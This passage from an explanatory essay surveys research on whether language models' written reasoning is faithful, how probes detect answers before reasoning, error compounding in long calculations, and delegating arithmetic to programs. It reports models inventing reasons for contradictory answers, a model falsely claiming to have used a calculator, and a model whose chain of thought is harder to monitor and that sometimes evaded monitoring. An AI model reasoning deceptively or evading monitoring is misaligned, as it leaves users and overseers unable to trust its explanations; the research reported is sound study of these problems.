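Written reasoning can also mislead when nobody has added a hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models to compare two things, such as whether one film came out later than another, then separately asked the same question with the two swapped. One correct answer is yes and the other is no, but models sometimes answered yes to both or no to both, with a plausible argument each time.

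In one example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no, on the grounds that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it often answered no again, this time on the grounds that the two places were too far apart for "south of" to mean anything. On questions about films, models sometimes gave a film different release dates in the two replies, which made the same answer seem right both times.

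The researchers used 4,834 pairs of questions and collected ten replies to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

1. The model was much more accurate on one version than on the other, by at least 50 percentage points.
2. It leaned toward yes or toward no on that type of question in general.
3. Its wrong answers went in the direction of that lean.

The results varied a lot between models:

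| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning | 0.04% |

The last figure represents only two pairs. Earlier versions of the study, which included more of the ambiguous questions, gave higher rates, from 3.2% to 19.6%.

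Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning was slightly less faithful with a reasoning limit of 64,000 tokens than with one of 1,024. With the lower limit, the model sometimes replied that it didn't have enough information, but with the higher one it tended to write a longer chain of thought and invent reasons for an answer.

The models may not have settled on yes or no first and then looked for reasons. The wording of a question can affect which facts a model recalls, and two different release dates may be two attempts to recall a poorly stored fact. Across the models with enough cases to analyze, changed facts were the only inconsistency in a median of 52% of unfaithful pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues think the models select facts to fit an answer, because they tend to get a fact right in one version and wrong in the other. But the study counted only pairs with a large difference in accuracy,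 so much of this pattern would appear even if the models weren't selecting facts to fit an answer.

Other cases provide better evidence. In a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs, the model used the same facts both times but changed its argument, which faulty recall can't explain. Probes could also partly detect the model's lean toward yes or no from its activity before it wrote any reasoning.

The same study found a different problem in difficult mathematics, where a model can reach a correct answer through unsound steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every positive whole number $n$ for which $2a^n+3b^n=4c^n$ has a solution in positive whole numbers. It correctly answered that only $n=1$ works. But for larger values of $n$ it had tried only one example, which failed, and then claimed that a "careful examination" ruled out all the others. In a separate conversation, the same model judged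 this step invalid.

### When the answer depends on the steps

Most of these questions don't require much written reasoning. A model can choose an option or compare two films in a single forward pass, so it may settle on an answer before it writes anything. If a problem is too long for one pass, the model has to write out intermediate results and use them later. That reasoning is harder to fake, because steps unrelated to the answer couldn't help the model find it.

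To test whether a model's written reasoning influences its answer, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut chains of thought short after each sentence and recorded the model's answer. If the answer no longer changes after a certain sentence, the model had probably reached its conclusion by that point. The paper warns that steps written after the model has settled on an answer can still describe correctly how it got there, and that steps that influence the answer can still be misleading.

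Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, combined this test with two others. They trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B from the models' internal activity at each point in the reasoning. They also used another model to check whether the reasoning written so far had reached an answer. If the probe can identify the answer long before the other model can, the text lags behind the network, and they call the reasoning performative.

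The table shows how differently the probe's accuracy and the reader's changed as the reasoning went on. A value near 0 means they improved together.

| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps. A probe could identify the model's answer earlier in the written reasoning on MMLU-Redux than on GPQA-Diamond. This difference was very clear for DeepSeek-R1 but weaker for GPT-OSS, which seems to write much of its reasoning after the network has computed the answer, even on hard questions. Smaller models needed more of the written reasoning before a probe could identify their answer, even on MMLU-Redux, probably because they had stored fewer of the facts.

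"Performative" may be too strong for some of this text. A model with a good first guess can still use the remaining steps to check it, and a probe that predicts the final answer can't distinguish a check from a performance. Boppana and colleagues also found that the model backtracked or had sudden insights almost only in replies where the probe's prediction shifted considerably. Those passages seem to reflect real uncertainty.

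Neither set of questions focuses on arithmetic, but the same distinction probably applies to it. Capable models can add 36 and 59 in one pass, so a description of carrying the 1 may have no effect on the answer, even if the model writes it before the answer. But even frontier models fail to multiply two five-digit numbers without written reasoning, so a model that writes out the partial products and gets the right answer almost certainly used them.

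#### How readable is the reasoning of newer models?

This argument holds only if a model can't do much more within a forward pass than it does now, and if it writes its steps in a form people can follow. Neither condition is certain to last. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that the model's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

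OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning in text that appears to be about something else, and therefore suggests that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the argument that necessary steps are harder to hide. The findings also come mainly from tests in which OpenAI asked the model to avoid detection, and there is no obvious reason for a model to conceal how it added two numbers.

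Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, a design in which activity passes through the same layers more than once, so a model can take more steps in a row without writing anything down. The safety experts Fortune spoke to worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might follow its example and take the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard on keeping reasoning readable. If a model can do more of a calculation before producing each token, a correct answer to a long problem will be weaker evidence that it used the steps it wrote.

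### Slips in faithful steps

A chain of thought can be an exact record of how the model reached its answer and still be wrong, because any step can contain an error. In the leap-day transcript, a single wrong date near the end made the answer wrong.

Slips become more likely as the working gets longer. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and never notices its mistakes, the chance that it gets $t$ steps right in a row is $p^t$. Sinha and colleagues turn this around to find the number of steps $H_s$ at which the chance of success falls to $s$:

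$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

The table gives the number of steps at which a model's chance of success falls to one half:

| Accuracy per step | Chance of 20 correct steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 7 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to its score on a test of single steps, but lets it handle tasks about ten times as long. A model that never gets a short sum wrong in everyday use may therefore still fail at a long calculation.

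The formula applies only if accuracy stays constant, and Sinha and colleagues found that it doesn't. They gave models one new number to add per turn, over many turns, with no written reasoning. Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models they tested, was almost perfect on the first turn. At a constant 99% accuracy, it should have had an even chance of getting through 69 turns without a mistake, but its chance fell below 50% within 15 turns.

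Part of the reason is that models tend to repeat their own mistakes. The researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy on the hundredth turn. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the share of earlier mistakes rose. A language model learns to produce likely continuations, and a conversation full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

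Larger models coped better with long conversations that contained no errors, but they were no better at ignoring errors. Removing the earlier turns helped. Reasoning also helped, and Qwen3 models that wrote a chain of thought stayed about as accurate even when all their previous answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible explanations: the training of reasoning models rewards correct answers rather than likely text, and these models don't see the reasoning from their earlier turns.

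This result concerns mistakes in previous turns. It doesn't show that a reasoning model can recover from a mistake in the chain of thought it is still writing, where later steps build on a wrong total. Models do sometimes correct such mistakes, which the formula doesn't account for, but they have to detect them first.

*PAL* gives a rough idea of how often a model's plan is sound but its calculation fails. The study took school-level word problems, replaced one number in each with a random number of up to seven digits, and compared Codex's reasoning on 25 pairs of original and altered problems. In 16 pairs, the model wrote nearly identical steps for both versions, so the large numbers had mostly affected the arithmetic.

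### Handing the calculation to a program

If the plan is right and the arithmetic is the weak point, the model can leave the arithmetic to a computer. In *PAL*, the prompt contained a few problems with short programs that solve them, but without the final answers. The model wrote a similar program for a new problem, and a Python interpreter ran it. To find the day after 28 February 2017, it could write:

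```
from datetime import date, timedelta
today = date(2017, 2, 28)
answer = today + timedelta(days=1)
```

Python returns 1 March 2017. The model doesn't need to supply the length of February or whether 2017 was a leap year, because Python's date functions handle both. The model has to identify today's date and recognize that the question is about the next day.

The table compares the three ways of answering, all with Codex:

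| Problems | Direct answer | Written steps | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems | 19.7% | 65.6% | 72.0% |
| The same problems with large numbers | 5.0% | 23.1% | 61.2% |
| Questions about dates | 49.9% | 64.8% | 76.2% |
| Counting objects of one kind | 37.6% | 73.0% | 96.7% |

(For the large numbers, the paper's text gives slightly different figures of 20.1% for written steps and 61.5% for programs.)

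The gain is greatest for large numbers, where written arithmetic is least reliable. Codex is long out of date, and current models make far fewer mistakes on problems like these. But in the more recent tests of very long sums and of conversions between calendars, the best results still came from models that could run a program.

Code also removes some of the doubt about faithfulness. If the system runs the program and returns its output, the program produced the number, and anyone can run it again to check. Young describes an approach by Lyu and colleagues that deliberately uses this property by translating a question into code or logical statements before solving it. The guarantee covers only the calculation, not why the model chose that program. It also doesn't apply if the model merely claims to have run one, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku falsely claimed to have used a calculator. Many chatbots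 display the code they have run, so users can check whether a program was used.

### Deciding when to use a tool

A calculator helps a model only if the model uses it. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested when six open models, with between 1.7 and 70 billion weights, use tools. Some tasks were calculations, from 235 × 48 to arithmetic with trillions. Others tested knowledge, or the ability to follow a long procedure such as finding a free slot among ten or more meetings. Most models could do the easy tasks unaided, but the hard ones were almost impossible without a tool.

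With no special instructions, the models used tools too often. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, about two per task. Overuse is safer than underuse because an unnecessary call wastes some time and money, while skipping a needed one can lead to a wrong answer.

The models were bad at judging when they needed a tool. When the prompt described tools as expensive, Qwen3-4B made fewer calls on hard tasks as well as easy ones, and each skipped call lowered accuracy about two and a half times as much on the hard tasks. Telling the models to think first about whether they needed a tool helped some of them a little. But it cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 79.5% to 31.2%, because the model wrote that it would use a tool and then never made a valid call.

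Sun, Liu and colleagues also trained probes to predict from a model's activity, before it wrote anything, whether it would fail without a tool. The probes scored between 0.89 and 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers conclude that the models already know when they need a tool but don't act on it. But like the probes that detect errors in addition, these could score well just by recognizing long numbers or a type of task the model usually gets wrong. They also did well among tasks of the same difficulty level, which is some evidence that they weren't only detecting difficulty, but each level still mixed many kinds of task.

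The probes are useful even if it is unclear what they detect. When the researchers used a probe to choose whether each model's reply opened with a sentence saying it needed a tool or one saying it could answer directly, the models made 38% fewer tool calls and lost only 1.7% in accuracy. All the models were open, and the results may not apply to the largest commercial ones.

### When the program answers a different question

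Codex got nearly a quarter of the date questions in *PAL* wrong even when it wrote programs to answer them. Python handles leap years and carries correctly, so apart from any mistakes in the answer key, these errors must come from the programs. Some programs may have failed to run, which is easy to notice, but a program that runs and calculates the wrong thing is harder to spot because its result looks as precise as a correct one.

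The following programs would all do their calculations perfectly:

| Question | What the program does | Its answer | What the user needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invoice from London dated 03/04/2026 is due in 30 days. When is that? | Reads the date as 4 March | 3 April | 3 May |
| A ten-day course of tablets starts on 5 October. What is the last day? | Adds 10 to the date | 15 October | 14 October |
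| When is the rent due, one month after 31 January 2026? | Counts a month as 30 days | 2 March | Probably 28 February |
| It is 9 p.m. on 7 October in New York. What is tomorrow's date? | Reads the date from a server set to UTC | 9 October | 8 October |
| What weekday was 2 September 1752 in London? | Applies today's calendar | Saturday | Wednesday |

In the last example, Britain was still using the Julian calendar, and the next day was Thursday, 14 September. Python's date functions apply the Gregorian calendar to every year, including those before a country adopted it. A model might explain this if asked about the history of the calendar, but still write a program that ignores it. It would again have stated a rule correctly and broken it, although every calculation was right.

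To find these mistakes, it helps to check the values the model put into the program and what the program counts, because checking the arithmetic or rerunning the program won't reveal them. In the tablet example, a user who tries a one-day course will see the problem immediately, because the program gives an end date of 6 October, the day after the course began.
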